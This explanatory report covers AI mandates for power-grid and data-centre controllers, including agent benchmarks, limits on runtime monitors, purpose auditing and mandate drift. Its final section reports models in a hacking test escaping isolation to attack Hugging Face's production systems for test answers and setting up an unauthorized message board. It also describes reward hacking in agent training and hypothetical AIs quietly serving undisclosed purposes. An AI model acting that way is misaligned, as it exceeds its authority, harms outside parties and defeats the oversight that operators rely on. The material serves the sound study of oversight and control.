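The US government's main program for AI in science, the Genesis Mission, also concentrates on studies and decisions. The Department of Energy wants AI to make grid decisions 20 to 100 times faster, in both planning and operations. In July 2026 it chose its first projects, nearly 300 across all fields (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects*, 2026). Brookhaven Lab leads a separate three-year, $14.2 million effort to build a model that can quickly simulate the effects of connecting new loads to the grid. Arizona State University will develop reliability tools with grid operators (ASU, 2026). Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has a project on decision-making for grid planning and operation, and the first-phase awards are for designing and testing research workflows (PNNL, 2026). None of these efforts is described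 as putting an AI in charge of grid equipment.

The speed target could still change how much authority the AI has in practice. At 100 times the speed, a decision that took an hour takes 36 seconds, but the person who has to approve it can't read 100 times faster. Either approval becomes the slowest step and the program loses much of the intended speedup, or people approve decisions they have barely examined.

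### "False-safe" conclusions

For an agent that only advises, the most dangerous mistake is to report that the grid is secure when it isn't. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) calls this a false-safe conclusion, in which the agent declares an unsafe state secure, or dismisses a dangerous outage, without a validated calculation to support the claim. The paper introduces a benchmark that compares what an agent reports with what it calculated.

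Grid engineers routinely check what would happen if a piece of equipment failed. The benchmark's first test covers two simultaneous failures on a standard model with 39 nodes and a total of 46 lines and transformers, which gives 1,035 possible pairs. The agent may run an exact calculation on only 80 pairs, and must then submit the 20 it considers most severe. Its six tools include two rough rankings to help it choose pairs, the exact calculation, and a tool that adjusts generators to relieve overloads. A hidden evaluator calculates all 1,035 pairs and checks the agent's log to see which of its claims the agent had tested. Each agent faces eight versions of the grid with different loads and generation.

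The main score is the share of the true worst 20 pairs that the agent both calculated and reported.

| Method | Pairs calculated (average) | Worst 20 reported with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Script that picks the most heavily loaded lines | 80 | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80 | 8% |
| Random choice | 80 | 8% |
| Command-R | 19 | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 28 | 1% |

The winning script simply takes one of the two rough rankings available to every agent and runs the exact calculation on the top 80 pairs. GPT-5.5 could have done the same and scored 52%. Its results also varied widely from one version of the grid to another. Command-R calculated some of the severe pairs but submitted a report in only one of the eight runs, so the evaluator never received most of what it found.

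GPT-5.5, Qwen3.5 and Mistral-Nemo reported only pairs they had calculated. They left out dangerous outages, but they didn't make unsupported claims about the ones they listed. The benchmark's formula for the false-safe rate counts both kinds of failure:

$$\text{FSR} = \frac{|D \setminus (R \cap V)|}{|D|}$$

D is the set of dangerous pairs, R is the set the agent reported, and V is the set it validated by calculation. A dangerous pair counts against the agent unless it is in both R and V. This criterion is broader than the ordinary meaning of "false-safe", since an agent that never called a pair safe is still penalized for leaving it out.

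Another problem with the formula is that even a perfect report in this test would have a false-safe rate of 62%. The evaluator treats the worst 5% of pairs, 52 in all, as dangerous, but a report can list only 20, so it must miss at least 32. The published results give recall instead of this rate. GPT-5.5's recall implies an average false-safe rate between 62% and 88%, but much of that comes from the 20-pair limit. Anyone who wants to use the rate as an acceptance test should first let the agent report as many pairs as it finds.

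A list of 20 calculated outages is good evidence about those outages, but not about the 955 pairs the agent never calculated. A control-room operator who takes the list as complete may wrongly conclude that the grid is safe, even though every line of the report is correct. A mandate for a study agent should therefore require it to report what it did not check.

Stronger models may score much higher. The test grid is also small, and its simplified calculation covers overloaded lines but ignores voltage. The test still shows that how good an agent's evidence is and how complete its search is need to be measured separately.

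A benchmark like this keeps the tools and instructions fixed, but operators in a real control room will change both. In July 2026 the US government announced Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and agents in power systems and other operational technology, built with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two methods. Configuration transfer changes one component, such as the prompt or the available tools, and measures the effect. Limit discovery makes a scenario harder until the model fails. Configuration transfer would be especially useful for mandates, because it could test whether an agent that behaves well with read-only tools still does so once it has a tool that opens breakers. The announcement gives no test results.

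### Agents that act on the grid

At the third level, where an AI acts only after approval, most work on grid agents is at the prototype stage. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) describes prototypes that pair an agent with a runtime gate, such as TwinGridShield. Researchers have studied direct action for longer, nearly always in simulation.

Much of that history comes from a series of competitions called "Learning to Run a Power Network", which use software from the French grid operator RTE. They focused on relieving overloaded lines by changing how lines connect to each other inside a substation. This is cheap because it reroutes power without paying any plant to change its output, but it is difficult because there are so many options. A substation with ten connections and two busbars (the conductors that join them) has up to 2⁹, or 512, arrangements, and a grid has many substations.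 *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers*, which reports on the first competition, notes that no existing solver could handle the full problem.

The agents had a clear mandate. According to Marot (2022), one of the organizers, an agent had data on the network's flows, production, consumption and layout, and could connect or disconnect a line or change the configuration of a substation. The 2021 edition added alarms, which an agent could send to the operator when it had low confidence in its next actions. Each alarm used up part of a limited attention budget. Later editions were also simulated, and in 2023 agents ran a synthetic network in five-minute steps, according to Artelys' *White paper L2RPN 2023* (2024).

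The competitions showed that agents could run a simulated network, but not that they were ready for a real one. *RL2Grid* (2025) presents a benchmark that adds operators' own safety constraints. Its contributors include staff from RTE, National Grid ESO in Britain and 50Hertz in Germany. The paper concludes that existing methods struggle with the uncertainty, long time horizons and hard physical limits of real grids.

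The closest case to direct AI control of a transmission grid is in China's Jiangsu province. It grew out of Grid Mind, a voltage-control framework presented in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Grid Mind did well on a test model with 14 nodes, but the test was easy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) found that the agent had learned two sets of voltage settings, and that an engineer could have used either one in every scenario without adjusting it.

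In November 2019 the developers installed a new version of the agent in the control center of the Jiangsu power company. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes its job on the grid around Zhangjiagang. Every five minutes the agent read voltages and power flows from the control center's software and chose a voltage setpoint for each of five power plants, which together had 12 generators. It had to keep voltages between 0.97 and 1.07 times their nominal value and line flows within their ratings, while reducing the energy lost in transmission. The agent is a fixed-interface controller, with even fewer outputs than the cooling controllers in the Trane experiments.

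Between December 3, 2019 and January 13, 2020, the team collected 7,249 snapshots of the grid. The agent found valid settings for 99.41% of them and reduced losses by an average of 3.6%. In 1,019 snapshots at least one voltage was out of bounds, and the agent fully corrected 1,014 of these.

The evidence from Diao and colleagues shows an agent calculating generator settings from live data, with a simulation checking the effects, rather than an AI running a province's generators. Although they write that the agent "adjusted" the generators' setpoints, they call their results numerical simulations. They describe closed-loop control, in which the agent's commands would reach equipment, as a pilot still under way. That pilot was to switch capacitors and reactors in one small zone.

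The test may have reused training data. The team made extra copies of the snapshots, shuffled them, and used 80% for training and 20% for testing. If the copies went into the same shuffle, most of the test snapshots were also in the training set. The reward formula, as printed and with voltages expressed as fractions of nominal, can also favor leaving a voltage out of bounds over correcting it. If one voltage is at 1.08, just above the limit, the formula deducts about 0.00001. If an action corrects that voltage but raises losses by 1%, the formula deducts 1.5. The agent earns a large reward only when it removes every violation and also cuts losses, which may be why it rarely faced this choice. Still, an operator who read only the written limits would not know that training had ranked the outcomes this way.

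Paper titles in this field can overstate how far the work has gone. *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (2024) tests its agents on three grid models, the largest of which represents the New England grid. Learned controllers that run working equipment are usually at the edges of the grid. The 2024 review lists one that tunes the inlet temperature of gas turbines in Dubai, another that optimizes combustion at coal-fired plants in China, and others in several building cooling systems.

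AI may gain more direct control through small devices. Virtual power plants are networks of home batteries, electric vehicles, thermostats and other equipment that software manages as one resource. CSIS expects AI to coordinate them and cites a Department of Energy projection that they could meet 10–20% of US peak demand by 2030. An error that is harmless in one thermostat would be a problem for the whole grid if it occurred in a million at the same moment, and a mandate written for each device would not address that problem.

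### Prudence, or a lack of evidence?

Grid operators have arguably been right to hold back from giving AI control. If a cooling controller fails, one building gets warm, but a bad action on a transmission grid can black out a region. Operators' existing tools for protection and dispatch work well and come with firmer guarantees, so replacing them with AI would bring limited gains and could cause large losses. The example of the California agents also suggests that operators can get a good part of the benefit, in saved hours of analysts' time, without letting AI switch anything.

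It is harder to argue that this caution has prevented harm. An AI that has never controlled a grid can't have caused a blackout by controlling one, so the lack of such blackouts is no evidence either way about how it would perform. The Jiangsu figures give a rough idea of how often it might have failed. At one decision every five minutes, a failure rate of 0.59% means between one and two decisions a day without valid settings. The effect would have depended on what happened next, and would probably have been very small if the old settings had stayed in place.

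Some of the reasons for the scarcity are unrelated to the AI's safety. CSIS cites complex regulation and missing standards, and Choi cites confidential data and the cost of hardware. Holding back also costs money. According to CSIS, congested power lines cost the United States more than $20 billion a year, and better estimates of what each line can carry would recover some of it.

Prudence is therefore a reasonable explanation for what operators have done, but their record doesn't show whether a learned controller would keep to its mandate on a live grid. Finding out would require an alternating-day experiment like the Trane one. An agent would switch capacitors in a single zone, and the operator would publish the violations, the overrides and the cases where the agent found no valid action. The pilot that Diao and colleagues described in 2020 had roughly the right scope.

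## Can a purpose be written as rules that a machine can check?

An experiment that counts an AI's violations needs a definition of a violation that a computer can apply. Operating limits are fairly easy to define this way, because a program can compare a reading with a number. Purpose restrictions are harder, because two identical commands can serve different purposes, and a rule based only on the command will treat them the same. Software can still check parts of a purpose restriction, such as which databases the AI opens and which machines it uses.

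### Permission and delegation as sets

In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) treats permission and delegation as sets. P contains every permitted action, and D contains the permitted actions that the AI's instructions assign to it. A scope violation is an action that changes state and is in P but not in D (P \ D).

Suppose a cooling AI's account can send commands to three chillers. Chiller 2 is under maintenance tonight, so the shift supervisor has assigned the AI only chillers 1 and 3. A command to start chiller 2 is in P, because the control system would accept it, but not in D. Starting the chiller would be a scope violation even if every temperature stayed in range.

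D is usually finer than P and changes faster. Organizations grant permissions by role and seldom revise them, but they assign work by task, and tasks can change every hour. In one of Kanchi's examples, a software service account can cancel any job in a project, while its current ticket covers a single sequence of jobs, and nobody rewrites the access policy for each ticket. Kanchi concludes that least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task needs, cannot be achieved at this level of detail on a large scale. People rely on process instead, so an engineer who restarts another team's service without being asked has made an unauthorized change even though no software prevented it.

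Other researchers want to shrink P towards D. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes granting access to critical systems only for the duration of one task, and giving any sub-agent only the part of that access it needs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes credentials that carry their own limits, and software that selects a token's permissions by matching them to a description of the task. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes building delegation into the access rules. It also suggests reusing existing permissions, so that an employee's AI assistant inherits the employee's rights to documents. That saves work, but it gives the assistant enough access for an entire job when its current task may need only three files.

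Kanchi's pessimism applies more to an office with hundreds of changing tickets than to a cooling plant. A fixed-interface controller with 12 outputs has a small P, and an engineer can remove chiller 2 from P for the night. The gap between P and D is a much bigger problem for a tool-using agent with general credentials.

Kanchi's definition of a scope violation counts only actions that change something, so it doesn't cover an agent that reads confidential records outside its assignment. If the operator cares about confidentiality, the mandate should count reads too.

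### Four actions by a cooling AI

Consider again the data-center AI whose only mandate is to cut the energy used for cooling. Suppose the company's trading desk has sold a reduction in the site's electricity demand from 5 to 7 p.m. The mandate does not cover trading. Here are four things the AI might do at 5 p.m.

| Action | Does it serve the mandate? | Can an access rule block it? |
|---|---|---|
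| Raise the chilled-water setpoint to 48°F to save energy | Yes | Yes, but the AI needs this action for its job |
| Raise the chilled-water setpoint to 48°F to deliver the electricity trade | No | Only by also blocking the energy-saving change |
| Query the tenants' data | No | Yes, by denying access to the database |
| Run a computing job on spare servers | No | Yes, by denying access to the servers |

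Access rules can stop the data query and the computing job without any concept of purpose, because each uses a resource that the AI doesn't need for cooling. The computing job would be harder to stop if it ran on the AI's own machine, where the AI has to compute anyway. The operator would then have to restrict which programs can run there.

The two setpoint changes are the same command. They have the same value, go to the same chiller at the same moment and have the same effect on the water. The command is in both P and D, so it is not a scope violation in either case. An operator could redefine D as a list of actions paired with purposes, but a gate receives only the action. The AI could label the command with its purpose, but an AI serving the trade could label it "energy saving".

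Existing access technology has the same limitation. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another, uses permissions with names like "files.read". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that such a permission doesn't specify the task's purpose, who may receive the files or when the task ends. Engineers can add recipients and an end date as fields that software checks, but if they add a purpose field, the software can check only that someone has filled it in.

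### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that if a monitor watches a single run of a system step by step and can intervene only by halting it, any policy the monitor enforces must meet three conditions.

1. The policy judges each run by itself. A system complies if every one of its runs passes the same test.
2. A run that has failed can't recover. The monitor doesn't know what will happen next, so it must stop a run that currently breaks the policy even if later steps would have put things right.
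3. Every failure shows up after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet all three are called safety properties. Informally, a safety property is a requirement that nothing bad happens, whether or not the bad thing is physically dangerous. One of Schneider's examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. To enforce it, the monitor needs to remember only whether the program has read a file. Most of a cooling mandate's rules for commands have the same form, such as "never set the water outside 42 to 52°F" or "never restart a chiller within two hours of stopping it".

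"Every request for more cooling eventually gets a response" is not a safety property, because a response could still come after any delay. Adding a ten-minute deadline makes it one, but a monitor that can only halt the AI still can't enforce it, because halting the AI doesn't stop the clock. Such a monitor can't enforce "the air entering the servers never exceeds 80°F" either, because the servers keep producing heat after the AI is halted. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined the theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. Luo and colleagues' constraints divide in the same way, with 59 on actions and 24 on plant conditions. A monitor that can also insert actions, such as starting a spare chiller, can enforce more properties than one that can only halt the AI.

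None of this helps with the trade, because the AI sends the same sequence of commands whichever purpose it has. The operator's remaining option is to enforce a stricter policy. Schneider points out that a monitor for a stricter policy also enforces any weaker policy that follows from it, though it may stop harmless runs. For example, the operator could freeze all setpoints on days when the trading desk has sold a reduction. This would stop the AI from changing setpoints to serve the trade, but it would also prevent legitimate savings on those days.

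### Rules about several runs

Some rules that a monitor can't check from a single run can be checked by comparing several. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced that term for properties of a system's whole set of runs. One example is a requirement that mean response time across all runs stay under one second. One run can be much slower without violating the requirement, so no single run shows whether the system complies.

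Their main examples concern the flow of information. One rule, noninterference, requires that commands from users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users observe. To check it, an analyst has to determine what the other users would have seen in a different run, without those commands.

The trading problem can take this form. If the AI works only to save energy, its setpoints should not depend on what the trading desk has sold. For any two runs t and t′ of the controller:

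$$\text{plant}(t) = \text{plant}(t') \;\Rightarrow\; \text{setpoints}(t) = \text{setpoints}(t')$$

Here "plant" means everything the AI legitimately uses, such as sensor readings and weather. An engineer can replay an evening twice, once with a sale on the trading desk's books and once without, using the same random seed so that exploration doesn't cause a difference between the runs. If the setpoints differ, the AI is responding to the trade.

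The comparison can detect problems that can't be seen in any single run. Suppose 46°F and 48°F would use exactly the same energy, and the controller chooses between them at random. An updated version chooses 48°F whenever the desk has sold a reduction. Every choice it makes was already acceptable, so a monitor that checks one run at a time would find no violation. Clarkson and Schneider illustrate the general point with a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit at random. The system is secure, but it becomes insecure if it is restricted to one of its permitted behaviors, always outputting the secret bit. By contrast, removing some of a system's runs can never break a safety property.

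Tools for checking such rules exist. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) presents two logics that can refer to several runs at once, an algorithm for checking a system model against them, and a prototype that handles part of one logic. A neural controller connected to a real plant is much harder to check than the small models that suit these tools. But replaying recorded evenings with one input changed takes little effort and is a good test, though it proves nothing about evenings nobody replayed.

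A fixed-interface controller offers a simpler safeguard. If none of its 50 inputs carries trading data, it can't respond to a particular sale. But it may receive the time and the temperature, and it could use these as proxies because demand reductions are most valuable on hot weekday evenings. A vendor could also build the purpose in through training, by rewarding the controller for low power use between 5 and 7 p.m. The controller would then serve the trade every evening without receiving any trading data. The replay test would find no difference, so an inspector would have to read the reward formula, which is the closest thing the controller has to a written purpose. A language-model agent may have no equivalent formula for its particular job.

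### A formal definition of purpose

Privacy lawyers and computer scientists faced the problem of checking purpose before it arose for AI agents. HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, lets hospital staff use a patient's record for treatment or billing but not for gossip. *Privacy through Accountability*, a review by privacy researchers, describes a complete translation of HIPAA's privacy rule into logic and an algorithm that checks records against it. According to the review, the algorithm can check conditions such as timing automatically, but someone has to check purposes and beliefs by other means.

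One way to handle the remainder is to approve sequences of steps in advance, as Jafari, Safavi-Naini and Sheppard propose in *Enforcing Purpose of Use via Workflows*. An action then counts as serving a purpose if it belongs to an approved workflow. This suits routines such as starting a chiller, but somebody still has to decide which workflows serve the purpose. This method also can't distinguish the two setpoint changes, because both would belong to the same workflow.

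*Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) defines an action as being for a purpose if it is part of a plan for satisfying that purpose as well as possible. The action doesn't have to succeed or be necessary. For example, a doctor who needs either a scan or a specialist's opinion acts for treatment whichever one they choose. But if the plan would have worked as well without the action, the action was not for that purpose.

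Their survey of 187 people suggests that people mostly judge an action's purpose by the plan behind it, not by its result. Participants read about a hospital that shares records with outside specialists only for treatment. When a case worker shared a record as part of a plan to treat the patient and the treatment failed, 95% said the worker had obeyed the rule. When the worker planned only to cut costs and the treatment happened to succeed, 71% said the worker had broken it. By the same standard, an AI's energy savings don't establish that it acted to save energy.

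The formal version describes the situation as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step planning under uncertainty. It lists the possible states and actions, the probability of moving from one state to another, and a reward that measures how well each action serves the purpose. The value of taking action a in state s is

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} t(s,a)(s')\,V^*(s')$$

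Here r is the immediate reward, t gives the probability of each next state s′, V* is the highest expected total reward from that state onwards, and γ makes later rewards count for less. An auditor then works through the log.

1. Build the model, with a reward for the permitted purpose only.
2. Calculate V*, the best achievable value, for every state.
3. For each logged action, compare its value with the best available. If Q*(s,a) is less than V*(s), somebody pursuing only that purpose would have done something else.
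4. Check also for redundant actions, which gain nothing over stopping.
5. If any action fails either check, report a violation. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

Tschantz and colleagues illustrate this with a physician who sends an X-ray to a private practice that the physician owns. In their model, the X-ray is clear enough for an immediate diagnosis 90% of the time. When it isn't, the practice's special test produces a diagnosis 80% of the time. A diagnosis is worth 12 points. If the X-ray is clear and γ is 0.9, an immediate diagnosis at the next step is worth 10.8 points, but sending the X-ray away first delays the diagnosis and reduces this to 9.72. A physician planning only for treatment wouldn't send a clear X-ray away, so the log is proof of a violation. If the X-ray is unclear, sending it is the best plan for treatment, but it also earns the physician a fee, and no one can tell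 from the log which motive the physician had. They call this "tenable deniability".

### Where the audit test fails

The cooling AI's trade has the same structure as the unclear X-ray. Suppose that raising the setpoint on a cool evening saves 40 kWh between 5 and 7 p.m. but uses an extra 10 kWh later, when the plant has to cool everything down again. The change saves 30 kWh overall, so it serves both purposes. On a hot evening, the recovery uses an extra 60 kWh, so the change increases total energy use by 20 kWh. An AI that works only to save energy would then leave the setpoint alone, while an AI that serves the trade would still raise it. The audit test can therefore detect the trade only on hot evenings.

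What the test can prove therefore depends on how the restriction is worded. It can prove that an AI broke the rule "only for saving energy", but never that it complied, because some other purpose might explain the same log. With the rule "not for trading", the test can sometimes prove compliance. For example, if the AI leaves the setpoint alone on a hot evening when a sale is in force, its behavior doesn't fit a trading plan. This assumes that the model of the plant is right and that an AI serving the trade would change the setpoint whenever that was profitable. Still, an auditor can check more when a mandate names the side-activities its owner most fears than when it only adds "and nothing else".

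Real controllers also fall short of the perfect planning that the test assumes. Tschantz and colleagues concede that their model sets unrealistically high standards for people. A learned cooling controller predicts energy use with some error and deliberately takes some exploratory actions, so a strict auditor would find violations every day even in a controller that had no other aim. The auditor could allow a tolerance to fix this, but the AI could use that tolerance to serve another purpose. If cooling draws 300 kW on average and the auditor ignores losses below 1%, the AI could divert about 26,000 kWh a year without failing the test.

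The calculation can also be slow. The largest models in the 2012 experiments had 16,250 states, and one audit took between four and 70 minutes on a laptop of the time. Fifty sensors with ten possible readings each have 10⁵⁰ combinations of readings, so an auditor of a real plant would need approximations. Tschantz and colleagues designed theirs to miss some violations rather than report false ones.

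A job with several legitimate purposes raises a further problem. Tschantz, Datta and Wing note in an earlier version of the work, *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), that people usually pursue several purposes at once, and that different actions in one plan may serve different purposes. A cooling AI might have to save energy, protect the servers and limit wear on the chillers. The auditor could combine these into one reward, but would need to know how much energy a degree of overheating is worth. Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get facility managers to supply such numbers.

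The tenants' data poses a similar problem if the mandate allows some use of it. An operator might let the AI read tenants' job schedules to predict heat, but forbid any other use. The access rule that blocked the query would then no longer apply. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2013) extends the planning definition from actions to the use of information, with a model that explicitly represents what the planner knows. The replay test also helps here. If changing the schedules changes the AI's emails as well as its setpoints, the AI is using the schedules for more than cooling.

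### Penalizing side effects

Another approach avoids defining purpose and discourages the AI from changing anything it doesn't need to change. The designer subtracts a penalty for side effects from the reward for the task:

$$R'(s_t,a_t) = R(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\, d(s_{t+1},\, b_{t+1})$$

R is the ordinary reward, b is a baseline state, d measures how far the actual state is from it, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. This approach is attractive because nobody has to list every possible side effect in advance. Researchers have proposed several versions, but each part of the formula has proved difficult.

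The baseline could be the plant's state when the AI started. But weather and other people's work constantly change the plant, and the AI would have a reason to resist those changes. The baseline could instead be the state the plant would be in if the AI had done nothing. That requires a good simulation and creates a perverse incentive known as offsetting. An AI that prevented a chiller from failing would have moved the plant away from this baseline, and it could reduce its penalty by letting the chiller fail later. Comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step removes this incentive, but the designer must then predict delayed effects separately. Doing nothing can also be dangerous in a cooling plant on a hot day.

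The distance d is also hard to choose. One method, relative reachability, penalizes an AI for making states harder to reach, so breaking a machine is penalized more than moving it. Another, attainable utility preservation, penalizes changes in the AI's ability to achieve a set of other goals. The best-known tests of both used small simulated worlds, where researchers could see every side effect. In a data center, d depends on what the designer measures. A query that copies tenants' records doesn't change temperatures or valve positions, so a penalty based on plant conditions would be close to zero.

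The weight λ has no obviously correct value. If it is too high, the best policy is to do almost nothing, and if it is too low, the AI gives little importance to side effects.

Even a perfect penalty would not solve the trading problem, because the two setpoint changes have identical effects on the plant. The method can discourage damage that nobody thought to forbid. It could therefore supplement a mandate's limits, particularly for irreversible damage, but it doesn't restrict the AI's purpose.

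### The case for specification as a discipline

*The Missing Layer* (Kumar and Jha, 2026) argues that writing specifications is the weak point in overseeing AI agents. It divides oversight into five layers: making the agent's behavior legible, specifying what people want, mediating its actions, evaluating it, and escalating problems to a person. The specification layer determines what the others check for, including what a monitor should flag and what a gate should block.

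They find that the specification of AI agents lacks a shared vocabulary, design principles, standards for combining specifications, and governance. In practice, they write, the specification is often a system prompt (the standing instructions given to a language model) that individual engineers edit without review or version control. They propose six principles. Experts in the field should be able to write the specification themselves. Specifications from different teams should combine without contradiction and use the same word for the same thing. Authors should assume that the agent or an outsider may try to break the rules. Every decision to block or allow should be traceable to a particular version of the specification, and every specification should have an owner and a process for changing it.

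In one of Kumar and Jha's worked examples, a travel-booking agent must keep its total charges within the user's budget, get confirmation within 60 seconds before any large payment, and remove the user's name and passport number from outside searches. In another, the specification for an agent that advises doctors on drug doses names the committee responsible for it and the two officials who must approve a new version. Kumar and Jha are also building a prototype for agents that load data into warehouses, but haven't yet reported measurements from it.

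Experience at the cooling sites supports much of Kumar and Jha's argument. Luo and colleagues had trouble with constraints that conflicted or were too strict, and these were mostly problems of specification. But plants have some of what Kumar and Jha find missing in software. Chemical works already follow formal procedures for changing safety equipment, and these could cover an AI's mandate with fairly little adaptation.

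Better rules still have to match what their writers meant. Schneider's ban on sending messages works only if the engineer identifies every way the system can send one, however obscure. A ban on starting computing jobs likewise has to cover the job scheduler, remote logins and any script that another program runs automatically. This takes detailed knowledge of the site, which is a good reason to involve the people who run it.

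The rules in Kumar and Jha's worked examples are also limited because they restrict outcomes but not the agent's reasons. An agent following the travel specification could choose a worse hotel because that hotel pays a commission, as long as the price fits the budget and the user confirms the payment. The specification has an owner, a version and a clear budget rule, but it doesn't specify the agent's purpose.

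Others doubt that a specification written in advance can cover an agent's scope. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) treats the oversight of security-testing agents as a monitoring problem, because each client's request sets a new boundary that no fixed policy could list. A cooling AI does the same job every five minutes for months, so writing down its boundaries is much more worthwhile.

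### Are good limits enough?

If purpose is so hard to check, an operator might sensibly ignore it and concentrate on limits. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, best support this position. They want to define an agent's authority for each task as a set of permitted effects: what it may read, change and spend, and what it may disclose and to whom. They argue that tools and plans change, but "consequences are what the principal actually cares to bound". If the servers stay cool, energy use falls and no data leaves the site, it is hard to say what the operator has lost when the AI's setpoint also helps a trader. Tschantz and colleagues make a similar concession. They think compliance is practically impossible to prove, but that this matters little because an agent whose whole log fits the permitted purpose is at least doing the right things, even if for the wrong reasons.

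This argument is largely right for a fixed-interface controller. The controller has few outputs, and the operator can add a performance requirement to the limits, such as keeping energy use within 2% of the best that a plant model can achieve. The AI then has little room to serve another purpose in ways that harm the operator. If the AI's list of inputs also excludes trading data and somebody has read its reward formula, the operator has most of what it wanted from the purpose restriction.

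The argument is weaker where the limits allow a wide range of settings. The 42 to 52°F range is wide because the AI needs different settings in different weather, and a setpoint of 48°F that is right on a cool evening can be wasteful on a hot one. A month of cool evenings without a violation would not show which purpose the AI was following, but that purpose would determine what it did when the weather changed. To tighten the limits until only the energy-saving setpoint remained, the operator would have to calculate that setpoint in advance, which is the job it gave the AI.

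Limits also cover only the effects that someone has listed. Kanchi found that agents could set back another agent's work by acting on their own assigned resources, and neither of the tested defenses detected this. Wei and Xiong's model is guaranteed to block unauthorized effects only if each tool's effects are described accurately, and they have not yet measured the model in a deployed system. They also acknowledge that the right limits depend on the plan. For example, an agent might be able to draft a report from approved records either locally or by sending them to an outside service. Permissions that exactly fit the second plan would still be excessive, because the agent could do the job without disclosing the records.

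Laws and contracts sometimes regulate the purpose for which data is used. European data-protection law requires organizations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to process it in ways incompatible with them. If a tenant allows the operator to use its job schedules only for cooling, using them to set the tenant's rent breaks the agreement even if the data never leaves the building. A limit on disclosure would not prevent this, so the operator would have to control which of its systems can act on the schedules.

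## How does an AI's activity drift away from its mandate?

Mandate drift is a growing gap between what an AI does, or may do, and what its mandate specifies. The gap can open because the AI's own behavior changes, the plant changes, engineers retrain the model, or managers extend its job. The operator needs to know the cause to choose the right fix. For example, recalibrating a sensor won't stop an agent from using spare computing power for unrelated tasks.

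There are six main routes to drift. The examples are illustrative.

| Route | How it could happen to an AI that cools a data center |
|---|---|
| The plant or its sensors change but the limits do not | Staff move the hottest servers to an aisle without a temperature sensor |
| People widen its authority step by step | The chief engineer raises the highest permitted setpoint after each quiet quarter |
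| The system optimizes a measure that departs from the goal | The AI improves the site's efficiency ratio without saving energy |
| Retraining changes the controller | A version trained on a mild winter runs the chillers differently in July |
| An agent takes up activity nobody asked for | An agent runs an unrelated job on its own machine at night |
| An agent misjudges its boundary | An agent told to look after cooling reschedules the tenants' computing jobs |

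### Changes to the plant and to the AI's authority

When a plant changes, an AI can keep following its mandate exactly even though the mandate no longer protects the equipment. A drifting sensor, like the one at a Trane site, can cause this, and so can relocated equipment. For example, a limit of 80°F on the air entering the servers protects them only if the sensor sits where the hottest air enters. If staff move the hottest servers to another aisle, the AI can hold the sensor at 78°F while those servers take in air at 85°F. The log will show no violation, and the software will still be the version the operator approved. Retesting the AI won't reveal the problem, so someone has to check whether the mandate still fits the plant.

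An AI's authority usually widens for good reasons. Google planned from the start to relax its cooling AI's limits as the technology matured. Suppose a chief engineer raises the highest allowed chilled-water setpoint by 1°F after every quarter without a violation. In two years the limit rises from 52 to 60°F, although nobody has decided that 60°F water is acceptable. Each review compares the new limit with the previous one and relies on a clean record from operating within a narrower range. The public evidence for this kind of drift consists mostly of plans like Google's, so it's hard to say how often it happens.

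Authority can also widen without any change in permissions. Some agent software gives the model a list of candidate actions at each step. Kanchi points out that an engineer can defend lengthening this list as a performance improvement, and that the permission system will record no change, because the agent's account could already perform the added actions. The list then includes more of P, the set of permitted actions, and Kanchi's experiments suggest that this matters a great deal.

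### Rewards and retraining

A learned system optimizes a number that only approximates what its owner wants. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba on how it trained an agent called ROME, describes this problem for programming tasks. Automated tests decide whether the agent earns a reward. If a test is brittle or the task is ambiguous, the agent can earn a reward for flawed work or miss one for sound work. The report calls the result "optimization drift", in which the agent learns to exploit weaknesses in the test instead of solving the task. To reduce this, the team put its training examples through four filters, and in the last one experts checked a sample by hand.

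OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, several of its models left an isolated environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for the test's answers so they could score higher. OpenAI had reduced their usual safeguards for the test.

OpenAI gave a fuller explanation in August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It reported that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models before the incident. The agents set up an unauthorized message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it appeared impossible, and some tried riskier strategies the longer they worked.

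Much of this effort could not have raised the agents' scores. Most of them already had the answer to their task, but they believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. They had read a public description of the test, but OpenAI's grader worked differently. In many cases they kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct answer. An inspector who had read the true scoring rule would not have predicted this, because the agents were acting on a mistaken version of it. Reading the reward formula is a good check on a cooling controller that has no beliefs about how engineers will grade it, but a much weaker check on an agent that has such beliefs.

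OpenAI also reviewed a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the incident. It found that attempts to search for hidden files, inspect system settings and probe the limits of tools became more common as the run went on, and that training then reinforced this behavior. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the incident, which is fair, since a rising rate in one run doesn't establish the cause.

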